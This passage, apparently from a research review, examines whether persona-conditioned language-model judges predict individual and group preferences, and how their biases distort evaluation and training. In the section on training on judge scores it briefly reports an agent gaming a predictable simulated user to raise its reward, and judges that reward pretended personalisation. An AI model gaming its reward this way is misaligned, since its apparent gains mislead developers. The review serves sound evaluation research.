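(1/9 + 6/9 × 2/3) / (7/9) = 5/7

Random annotators would therefore differ from the consensus 28.6% of the time, not far above the real rates. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the same items again later, so we don't know how much of their disagreement was stable.

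### Benchmarks with newer models

More recent models can score higher, but the figures don't always measure personalisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that each came with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that avoided it. The judge had to pick the response that followed the list.

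Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. All three models now have successors. The researchers present the peak of 75.94% as evidence that models struggle with personalisation, but the judges saw nothing about the user, so this figure corresponds to the no-persona baseline described above.

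Adding the user's past questions to the prompt generally made general-purpose judges less accurate. Giving Gemini 3 Flash the actual list of what the user wanted raised its accuracy to between 98% and 99%. Models can evidently apply stated preferences but struggle to infer them from the user's history.

Ma and colleagues attribute the high accuracy without a profile to the overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. The way the pairs were constructed probably raises accuracy too. Human raters gave the preferred responses at least 4.89 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others at most 4.55. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished the two kinds of response with 61% to 65% accuracy. A judge that scores 65% on this benchmark may therefore have learned nothing about personal preferences. The benchmark also doesn't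 record which response the user would have chosen.

On another benchmark, *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the best models reached about 80% accuracy when given a persona. Nine outside evaluators determined the correct answers by choosing the response that best suited the persona, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the evaluators agreed poorly. The score therefore measures agreement with outside evaluators on relatively clear cases, and a model that shares their stereotypes would do well.

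The results are worse when the ratings come from real users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 people as they used a personalised tool for searching scientific papers. The users were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. None of the four model judges tested ever predicted the users' satisfaction better than always giving the most common answer would.

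### Where models predict better than people

The best evidence in favour of model judges concerns groups. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The true percentages came from group members' own ratings of 120 comments, with at least 50 members of the relevant group rating each comment.

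A single GPT model estimate of how many group members would find a comment toxic was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the number, and their estimates varied more. For women's ratings, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

That is still a large error. If 60% of a group would call a comment toxic, averaging k yes-or-no answers from its members gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / k. With four answers, the typical error is √0.06, or about 24 percentage points. The model's estimate is useful mainly because evaluators often can't collect even four ratings per group for every new response.

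These results also don't show that a model can predict individuals, which Amin and colleagues describe as a harder problem. A good estimate of a group's average lets an evaluator work out the group's most common answer without collecting ratings. A persona judge would then have to predict the user's answers more accurately than that common answer does to show that it captures anything more about the user.

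The advantage also has limits within groups. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, the error of the one model tested grew as the groups became more specific, for example from "college-educated people" to "college-educated Black women", and was generally larger for less common racial groups. Letting models reason before they answered sometimes made their estimates of toxicity worse, because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting a group's reaction. People were significantly better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's ratings of each comment would differ.

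## How distorted predictions bias the scores of the systems being graded

A persona judge's mistakes matter to an evaluator only if they change a system's score or the choice between two systems. Many don't, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Caricature and flattening can still bias the average in several ways. The worked examples use invented numbers, so they show how the errors arise but not how large they usually are.

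### Overstating the benefit of tailoring

Suppose there are two groups of users of the same size. In group 1, 60% prefer style A, and in group 2, 60% prefer style B. A system that sends A to everybody gives 50% of users the style they prefer. A system that sends each group its more popular style does so for 60% of users, so tailoring by group adds 10 percentage points.

A modal judge predicts that everyone in group 1 prefers A and everyone in group 2 prefers B, so it scores the untailored system at 50% and the tailored one at 100%. The apparent benefit of tailoring is five times the real one, and the scores don't reflect the 40% of users who still get the wrong style.

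The modal judge overstates the gain from tailoring most when each group is closely divided, which is also when tailoring helps least. If a share m of each group prefers its more popular style, tailoring really adds m − 0.5, but the modal judge's scores always show a gain of 0.5. That is five times the real gain when m is 60%, twice when m is 75% and 1.1 times when m is 95%.

Caricature also inflates the measured gain from tailoring, even when the evaluator averages probabilities. The real gap between the groups is 20 points (60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A), and the gain from tailoring is half the gap, or 10 points. A judge that predicts 80% and 20% triples the gap, so it reports a gain of 30 points. If the 2.3-fold exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on American survey questions carried over to choices between responses, a real gain of 10 points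 would look like 23. A judge that understates the gap makes tailoring look less useful than it is.

Now add a third system, which learns from each user's past chats and sends everyone the style they prefer.

| System | Users who really get their preferred style | Modal judge's score | Score from a calibrated judge that knows only the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A for everybody | 50% | 50% | 50% |
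| Each group's more popular style | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Each person's preferred style | 100% | 60% | 52% |

The modal judge treats the best system's correct choices for minorities as mistakes. The calibrated judge scores the first two systems correctly but also ranks the best system below the one that tailors by group. The best system's score under this judge is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The calibrated judge fails because its probability of 0.6 is right for group 1 as a whole but wrong for the members who get A from the third system, since they all prefer A. Calibration on one set of responses doesn't carry over to responses that a system chose using information the judge lacks. For a fair comparison, the judge needs all the evidence about each user that the systems had.

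### Ranking the worse system first

Suppose three groups of equal size compare systems P and Q, and 55%, 55% and 20% of their members prefer P. P's true win rate is the average, 43%, so Q is better. A modal judge assigns each group's majority preference to all its members, so it reports a win rate of 67% for P. It therefore ranks the wrong system first, much as an election by district can give victory to the party with fewer votes.

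Modal scores also track changes in a system badly. If a new version of P raised its share in the third group from 20% to 49%, the true win rate would rise by 10 points, but the modal score wouldn't change. If P's share fell from 55% to 49% in one of the other groups, the true win rate would fall by only 2 points, but the modal score would drop from 67% to 33%.

Overconfident probabilities produce a milder version of the error. Raising the judge's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives P a win rate of 46%, which still puts Q first, but raising them to the eighth power gives P 56% and puts it ahead of Q.

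Real judges may get the order right more often than these examples suggest. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 returning PRISM participants to talk with four systems, without knowing which was which, and rank them. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another received a description of the user in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one with a separate adjustment learned for each person. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the same conversations, and asked it to rank the systems as that participant.

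GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite in 40% of trials, against 25% by chance. The participants' own 0–100 ratings, which the researchers used as a ceiling, matched the favourite in their rankings in 69% of trials. But the overall strengths that the researchers estimated from GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from people's rankings, though a high correlation is easier to reach with only four systems. GPT-4o's errors about individuals had mostly cancelled out. One of these errors was a strong position bias. GPT-4o ranked the system listed first in its prompt as the best in 34% of trials, and the system listed last as the best in 15%. This bias cancelled out because the researchers had randomised the order.

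GPT-4o's only mistake in the overall order was to swap the top two models, placing the one fine-tuned on pooled ratings above the one adjusted to each person. GPT-4o is likely to get this kind of comparison wrong, because it saw only a profile of each person, while the individually adjusted model had learned from that person's ratings. The swap is weak evidence of this, though, because people's rankings didn't separate the two models significantly either, and their ratings put the models only 1.5 points apart out of 100.

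### When exaggerated differences cancel

Caricature can leave an overall win rate untouched. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 prefer system P, and the judge predicts 70% and 40%. The result depends on the mix of users:

| Share of users in group 1 | True win rate for P | Judge's win rate for P |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 20% | 52% | 46% |

In equal groups the two errors cancel exactly. In the last row they reverse the result. If the judge pushes the groups apart by moving each one c points, the error in the win rate is:

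error = c × (w₁ − w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the users, and c is 10.

If the judge exaggerated every group's distance from the overall average by the same factor, the errors would cancel whatever the groups' sizes, because those distances, weighted by group size, add up to zero. This holds only for the mix of users that produced the average, so the error can return if an evaluator recruits personas in different proportions or reweights the results afterwards. A judge may also distort only one group. If it predicted 90% for group 1 and got group 2 right, the reported win rate for equal groups would be 70% instead of 55%.

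Even when distorted predictions leave the average rating unchanged, they can bias the share of users who give at least a certain rating, which evaluators often report. In the earlier example of two groups of five, the real ratings and all three distorted versions have the same average, but the number of satisfied users differs among them.

| | Average | Users rating the response 7 or higher | Users rating it 8 or higher |
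|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 5.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Caricature only | 5.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Flattening only | 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.5 | 50% | 0% |

Errors that cancel out in an overall score remain in scores reported by group. In the win-rate example, the judge turns a 10-point gap between groups into a 30-point gap. If a company required every group to prefer P at least 45% of the time, the judge would wrongly fail P. Scores broken down by political views look especially risky. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in models' answers, although flattening also inflates the models' figure.

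Occhipinti and colleagues found that the judge can also be less accurate for some groups even without a user profile. An evaluator who checks the judge only against pooled ratings would not know to trust its scores less for those groups.

### False precision

Suppose an evaluator runs a judge on 1,000 personas and 600 of them prefer system P. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. Now suppose the personas fall into ten groups of 100 and the judge gives every persona in a group the same verdict. The evaluator effectively has ten verdicts, six of them for P, so the standard error is 15 points and the interval runs from about 30% to 90%.

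Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of personas in each group and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. When ρ is 1, the 1,000 personas provide only as much information as 10 independent ones. Even when ρ is 0.1, they provide only as much as 92.

This formula treats the ten groups as a sample from many possible groups. If the ten groups include all the system's users, there is no sampling error from the choice of groups, and ten correct probabilities would give the exact win rate. The remaining error is in the ten predictions themselves. Adding personas to the same groups can't reduce that error, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it.

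Long persona descriptions may not add many distinct cases either. Suchecki and Florès compare their simulated respondents to the output of a consistent rule applied to a few cues. If so, two personas that differ only in other details will get nearly the same answer.

Survey questions show how large the hidden error can be. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth r respondents if its squared error equals the average error from asking r people at random:

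r = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's squared error, both summed over the options. If people split 60–40 and the model predicts 70–30, V is 0.48 and G is 0.02, so the prediction is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people. The researchers average V and G over many questions before dividing.

Sixteen models estimated the percentage of a population that would choose each answer to a survey question. On 961 questions from older surveys, their estimates were about as accurate as a survey of 6 to 23 people, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49 people. For a question that splits 60–40, a survey of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, but an evaluator who counted 1,000 personas as 1,000 respondents would report an error of 1.5 points.

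Simulating 16 personas did not consistently beat asking the model for the percentages directly. Using more models barely helped. If the 16 models had made unrelated errors, their combined predictions would have been as informative as 207 people on the older surveys, but the best combination was only as informative as 25. The two strongest models' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, and when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement among a panel of judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

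The figures are averages over national populations, and half of the best model's squared error came from a tenth of the questions. They also concern opinions, not choices between two responses, so a judge could be worth more or less on those choices. An evaluator would have to measure its worth on similar choices by real people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) describes a related method that uses questions with known human answers to choose how many simulated answers to count, so that the confidence interval is valid. The method counts fewer simulated answers when the real and simulated distributions differ more, so a less accurate judge gets a wider interval however many personas the evaluator runs.

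### Training on the judge's scores

Developers also use judges to improve a system. They can generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the system to write replies that score well. Both practices favour replies that the judge overrates.

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality T plus an unrelated error E, and the relationship between scores and quality is a straight line. Each extra point of score then brings an expected improvement in quality of:

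Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Half of the apparent improvement is real if the errors have the same variance as quality, and a quarter is real if they have three times the variance.

Stereotyped errors can do more harm than that, because they push in the same direction for every member of a group. For the retired nurse's question about assisted dying, suppose 45% of Catholic users would prefer a reply built around church teaching to a neutral one, but the judge predicts 70%. A developer who follows the judge sends every Catholic the religious reply. The predicted share of satisfied users rises from 30% to 70%, while the real share falls from 55% to 45%. If the developer trains the system on these choices, it will keep giving Catholics the religious reply even after the judge is no longer used.

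If a judge flattens a group's preferences by always choosing the most common one, it never rewards the reply that a 40% minority prefers. A system trained on that judge's scores may then stop producing that reply.

The claims above rest on argument. The closest experiments trained systems against simulated users, not persona judges. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulators, using the same training method and the same judges to supply the reward. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user, and another was fine-tuned on messages people had typed to chatbots.

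In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, so its higher training scores brought no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. On an automatic benchmark built from real conversations, giving the role-player random personas, such as an impatient user, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55% to 61%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a win rate of 68%. Some of the gain from personas came from starting the conversations with real users' opening messages, which alone raised the rate to 60%.

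*LOGIGEN* (2026) tested the effect of variety more directly by changing the temperature of the model that played the user. At temperature 0.1, the training reward kept rising while the agent got worse at its tasks, apparently because it had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from a predictable user. At 1.0, the agent's performance did not decline. This supports the concern about lost variety, although the variety came from random sampling rather than differences between members of a group.

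A scorer can also prefer stereotyped content outright. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models, which score replies during training, can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Adding a target group to the prompt wasn't enough to fix this. The result doesn't show how much training on these rewards would change a system.

### One model in every role

The errors are hardest to notice when one model writes the personas, plays the users and grades the replies. Suppose 60% of a group holds some view, and at each stage the model squares the odds in favour of the more common view. The share would grow from 60% to 69% among the personas, 84% in the conversations and 96% in the verdicts. The results would look consistent because the evaluator would only be comparing the model's assumptions with one another.

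Kirk and colleagues tested two of the three roles. In a second condition, GPT-4o played each participant in the conversations before ranking the systems. The average rank correlation with the real participant's ranking fell from 0.22 to 0.11, and GPT-4o identified the favourite in 32% of trials instead of 40%.

Simulated users also tended to discuss standard policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. The simulated users' messages were much more alike than real people's. On a scale from 1 to 10, their tendency to repeat their own profiles averaged 3.6, compared with 1.4 for real people. The systems gave simulated users more sycophantic and more opinionated answers than they gave real people, so the evaluation no longer measured how the systems would behave with real users.

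This condition still ranked all four systems in the same order as people did. The study also can't show what happens when one model fills all three roles, because the personas came from real participants and the graded systems were versions of Llama.

The bias may raise scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong. As graders, the models often gave higher ratings than people did. If every system gains equally, the ranking stays the same, but a system that relies on cooperative users will gain more than the others.

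Scores can also be biased if the judging model wrote some of the replies it grades. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's answers to specialist medical questions, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than outside judges did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies of this bias and attributed about 90% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better, so the size of the bias is in dispute. This bias is separate from caricature and flattening, but any that remains favours the same system for every persona, so averaging across personas doesn't remove it.

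### Judges that see too little difference between users

The earliest direct evidence about choices between responses comes from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*. They collected about 10,000 open-ended prompts, each with eight good responses from leading models of the time. They gave a reward model 500 invented personas and recorded which response it scored highest for each persona.

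On about 90% of prompts, more than half of the personas chose the same response. Only about 30% of prompts had votes for five or more of the eight responses. The personas' similar choices also affected the systems' scores, strongly favouring four of the eight models that had written the responses.

The researchers compared this with simulated users of their own design. Each was a random weighted mixture of ten reward models, so one user might weight the first model heavily while another blended several. Among 1,000 of these users, a single response won a majority on only about half of the prompts, and at least five responses each received at least one vote on about 60%.

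This looks like flattening, but the study can't establish it. Zollo and colleagues describe the personas' preferences as homogeneous compared with people's, although no people voted on these responses. The comparison group's variety depends on a setting the researchers chose, and a response is more likely to receive at least one vote from 1,000 users than from 500. Recording only each persona's top choice also hides how close the choices were, since 500 personas that each rate the same response slightly higher than the others will vote unanimously. The researchers also prompted a reward model, which is trained to score replies for people in general, so the persona may have little effect on its scores.

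### Judges that reward the appearance of personalisation

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that the benefit of tailoring replies to users was overstated in practice. They extracted facts about users from real chatbot conversations and had five models write replies using the relevant ones. Three human annotators and the same five models then judged each reply against a generic one, on a scale where 3 meant no preference and 5 meant a strong preference for the personalised reply.

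| Judge | Average rating | Benefit above neutral | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | 0.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The judges estimated the benefit of personalisation at 2.3 to 5.8 times what human ratings showed. People rated 55% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones. Llama's ratings correlated best with people's but were also the most inflated, so a judge can rank replies relatively well and still badly overstate how much personalisation helps.

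Part of the explanation may be that some judges reward a reply for mentioning a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning. Several of the open-weight judges rated such replies higher. Explicit mentions made little difference to people's ratings (0.03 points) or to GPT-5.4's, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies containing them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned facts more often in their own replies also rewarded mentions more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90, though this is based on only five models.

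These results show a fault related to caricature. They don't show caricature itself, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare predicted differences between groups with real ones, and a judge can reward name-dropping while being right about how groups differ. An earlier step in the study comes closer to caricature. Asked which facts about a user should influence the answer to a new question, people picked about 20% and the models 40% to 60%. Giving facts about a person too much weight could also exaggerate group differences. But the annotators were strangers guessing on the user's behalf, so the users themselves might have valued the personalised replies more or less than the annotators did.

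Judges can also err against personalisation. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise replies that used too much or too little of what a system knew about a user. On 100 scenarios, two human annotators each caught 94% of the replies that used too little, while the best model judge caught 64%. Across the benchmark, judges said that 27% of the replies that used too little had used too much, which would lead a developer to reduce personalisation when the replies needed more. This error, too, concerns how a reply uses information, not how groups differ.

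*APM* isolates how much a judge rewards replies for merely appearing to know the user. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Qwen 3.5 27B answered 100 prompts twice, once normally and once as if it knew the user, and another model rated both sets of replies.

| What the judge rated | Normal replies | Replies that pretended to know the user |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |
| Personalisation, with no user profile | 1.90 | 8.89 |
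| Personalisation for a list of user traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalisation for a detailed persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |

Giving the judge a persona reduced the inflation but didn't remove it. (The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, so an average of 0.81 suggests that some scores fell outside it.) The fake replies contained no information about anyone, so the higher scores can't reflect a correct prediction of what the user would like. They also don't demonstrate caricature or flattening, because the traits and personas were assigned without human ratings to compare them with. But they show that training on such a judge could reward pretence while the judge rates the replies as worse.

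The benchmark's solution is to make users' preferences arbitrary. It describes each simulated user by traits such as "enthusiastic" and draws at random which style of reply goes with each trait. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies, and in another they might want the reverse. The reward for a reply is:

reward = Σ (preference for style j) × (judge's score for style j)

Each preference is as likely to be positive as negative, so a reply that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero. This holds even if the judge overrates persuasive writing, because the error raises the reward in half the runs and lowers it in the other half. Stereotypes don't help either, since the link between traits and preferences is new each time.

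Under these conditions, the best method trained a classifier to infer a user's preferred style from two earlier prompts. With Qwen 3.5 27B, its replies beat the unpersonalised ones for 1.79 times as many users as they lost for. When the researchers supplied the correct style directly, the ratio was 2.88. The test can therefore detect real adaptation without rewarding stereotypes. But because the preferences are random, it can't show whether a judge predicts what real people want.

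## Changing what the judge is told and how it answers

An evaluator can prevent some of these errors by changing the persona, the form of the judge's answer or the model. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and text-rating tasks. Some changes make a simulated group look more realistic but don't improve predictions about its members.

### Choosing the facts in the persona

The easiest change is to put different facts in the persona. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing them, using four general surveys from the United States and Germany. From each survey they took ten questions on which people mostly agreed and ten that divided them. In the German data, for example, almost nobody objected to unmarried couples as neighbours, but respondents split nearly evenly on whether most people can be trusted. Each persona listed five of a participant's other survey answers, and six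 open-weight models predicted that participant's answer to the target question.

The best method was to pick the five variables that correlated most strongly with the target answer in the survey data. Asking the model which five mattered worked less well, and its choices varied between runs. The variable that Llama 3.3 70B chose most often for a question came up in 57% of runs on average, and for the smallest models the figure was about 15%.

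Models did better with personas on questions that divided people, and better without them on questions where people agreed. Fröhling and colleagues take this as a sign that relevant facts let a model capture real disagreement. Their measure can't establish that, because it compares only the overall distributions of answers, and useless personas could produce the same pattern. For example, a model without a persona might always answer yes. To match the distribution of people's answers, it would have to change 5% of its answers on a question where 95% of people say yes, and half on a question where 50% do. If personas then made it say yes for an arbitrary half of the people, it would match the divided question perfectly, but its error on the other question would rise from 5% to 45%.

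*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) asked two small models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a persona of eight demographic facts about each American respondent, and compared each prediction with that person's answer. With the persona, the share of exact matches went from 37.0% to 36.6% in Llama 2 13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% in Qwen3 4B. Neither change was significant, and random guessing scored 27.3%. The largest shifts came in very small groups. For four farm owners, the persona lowered one model's score by 2 points and raised the other's by 6, which could easily be chance.

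Taday Morocho and colleagues used the same eight facts for every question, so their result isn't evidence against choosing facts by correlation. But that method is harder to apply to a persona judge, because each pair of responses is new, whereas survey questions recur. An evaluator would have to correlate users' attributes with a preference that recurs across pairs, such as choosing the response that takes a position. For the retired nurse, a record of how she reacted to earlier noncommittal answers would probably be more useful than her religion.

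Adding every available fact is risky too. Fröhling and colleagues cite an experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered models' accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with right answers. They also cite Hwang and colleagues, who found that three past opinions on similar topics worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined.

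### Wording the persona

The same facts about a persona can produce different answers depending on how the prompt presents them. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine wordings on five instruction-tuned models. They told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asked it to think of a Hispanic woman, or continued an interview in which the persona had stated her gender and ethnicity. They identified the group with a plain label, a labelled category or a surname with a title.

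When the models wrote self-descriptions, both the interview format and the names reduced stereotyped vocabulary, such as Black personas' references to resilience. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, Gemma 3 27B wrote about 70% of its self-descriptions in another language. The interview format eliminated this switch in Gemma but made it more common in Llama 3.1 8B.

The gains were smaller on survey questions, which are closer to a judge's ratings. For OLMo 2 7B, the best model, the average distance from a group's real answers was 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 with an interview that stated the labels, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Names brought no improvement. A wording that improves free text may therefore not improve scores.

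The cue also affects whether groups appear to differ. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers signalled users' age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, and seven models answered those users' requests for advice and writing help. The researchers tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for differences between groups.

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with a significant difference |
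|---|---|
| Name in the developer's instructions | 1 of 24 |
| Real chat history | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Average answers under different cues still correlated at 0.91 or more, so a check of overall agreement would have missed the differences between cues. The models were answering users, not predicting their judgments, and with over ten million answers, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Even so, testing for caricature with only one cue could lead to a conclusion that another cue would contradict.

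Weeber and colleagues recommend testing several cues. For a persona judge, that means running the same comparisons with at least two wordings and averaging the probabilities, which at least doubles the number of judgments. Averaging reduces errors specific to one wording but leaves any stereotype that all the wordings trigger. If two wordings rank the systems differently, the evaluator needs human ratings to settle the order.

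### Inferring a profile from past choices

Most users have never filled in a profile, but many have chosen between responses. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe a way to turn those choices into a prompt for the judge:

1. The model sees some of the user's past pairs, guesses which response the user chose and explains why. The procedure discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with different subsets and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user.
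2. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the procedure repeats the first step to find the most informative past choices. The judge receives these along with the persona.

The researchers tested the method on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They kept only pairs on which five model judges disagreed strongly, so the accuracies are lower than on unfiltered data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

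| What the judge had | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Running notes on the user | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Written persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The headline gain of 4.4 points is the full method's improvement over running notes on Chatbot Arena. The past choices account for all of it, since adding the persona to them didn't help and the persona alone did no better than an empty prompt. Personas did help the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Chatbot Arena, where its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona written using instructions optimised on the larger model. Adding past choices raised it to 61.6%.

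The written personas may be too generic to help a stronger model. GPT-4o mini compared the personas from Llama 3.3 70B with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. It rated 56% of the personas a strong match, but also about 46% when the researchers paired personas with random users.

The procedure needs at least five choices per user, and many model calls to process them. On Chatbot Arena, each additional choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points, in a test of up to 15 choices. With so few choices, the selection step can easily pick a candidate set that was right by chance. If ten candidate sets each have an even chance of predicting any given choice, and the procedure checks them against three choices, the probability that at least one set gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%.

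The method also beat an empty prompt in 12 of 14 comparisons with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. Both exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, where the Pro version's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained these models on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would leave less for a profile to add.

### Using ratings or values in place of demographics

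A record of someone's past ratings can contain preferences that demographics miss. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much each kind of evidence helps. They trained a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B to predict ratings from each kind, and one copy with no information about the rater. The information in a description is the resulting drop in the average penalty:

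information = average of −log p(real answer) without it − average of −log p(real answer) with it

If a description raised the probability of every real answer from 0.5 to 0.6, it would contain log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 units of information.

The researchers compared a person's demographics, examples of their past ratings, and a "value profile" that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from those examples. A profile might describe someone as having a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity. Past ratings contained the most information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On OpinionQA, however, demographics were more informative than value profiles because the demographics included political affiliation, which predicts answers to political questions well.

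Value profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the examples on all four large datasets. "Usable" means information the model could extract, which may be a small part of what distinguishes people. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" are values, rights and duties rather than individual people. The task closest to a persona judge's was choosing between chatbot responses, and its results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

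A written profile has the advantage that people can read and correct it. A system that infers someone's values can expose things the person would rather keep private, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles.

They also grouped raters by values. On OpinionQA and a set of toxicity ratings, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as individual profiles. The OpinionQA groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, but the toxicity groups cut across all demographic categories. An evaluator with too few ratings per user to build individual profiles could assign each user to the shared profile that best predicts their known choices.

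Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Demographics* why demographics can seem more useful than they are. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict people's ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Some versions also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number. Demographics improved predictions of how the same people rated new texts, but the ID improved them more, and adding demographics to the ID made no real difference.

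The gain from demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. Such a combination worked like an ID, so the model could predict ratings from what it had learned about that individual. Raters with common combinations gained little, and neither demographics nor IDs helped with raters who were not in the training data. An evaluator who tests a fine-tuned judge on its own training raters could therefore mistake memory of individuals for knowledge of groups. Orlikowski and colleagues mention an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues that found instead that demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse, so the result may depend on the data and the model design.

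A model can't learn anything about a new user from an ID, but it can from past ratings in the prompt, which is why Sorensen and colleagues' models could make better predictions for people outside the training data.

### Taking the answer as a verdict, a probability or a distribution

If the evaluator needs only the distribution of a group's answers, the judge can state it directly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this with other ways of getting a distribution from a model. Its questions cover American opinions, international opinions and interest in books. It measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real group's.

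| How GPT-4 gave the distribution | Error |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| A written sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 |
| The same probabilities, evened out with a temperature | 0.273 |
| Equal percentages for every option (no model) | 0.363 |

GPT-4's raw probabilities were less accurate than assuming an even split. An evaluator looking only at them would have concluded that the model had almost no useful information about the groups. Some of the written sequence's error comes from its length, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. The prompts named the group, and some also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. An evaluator may not have those answers.

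These models are old, but some later ones had the same problem with raw probabilities. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It usually identified the majority opinion, so its single verdicts were still useful.

A stated distribution for each question also loses the connections between one person's answers. Suppose 60% of a group prefers system P on each of three questions. If the same people prefer it every time, 60% of users prefer P on all three. If the preferences are independent across questions, only 22% do. An evaluator who wants to know how many users a system consistently satisfies has to model each person's answers together.

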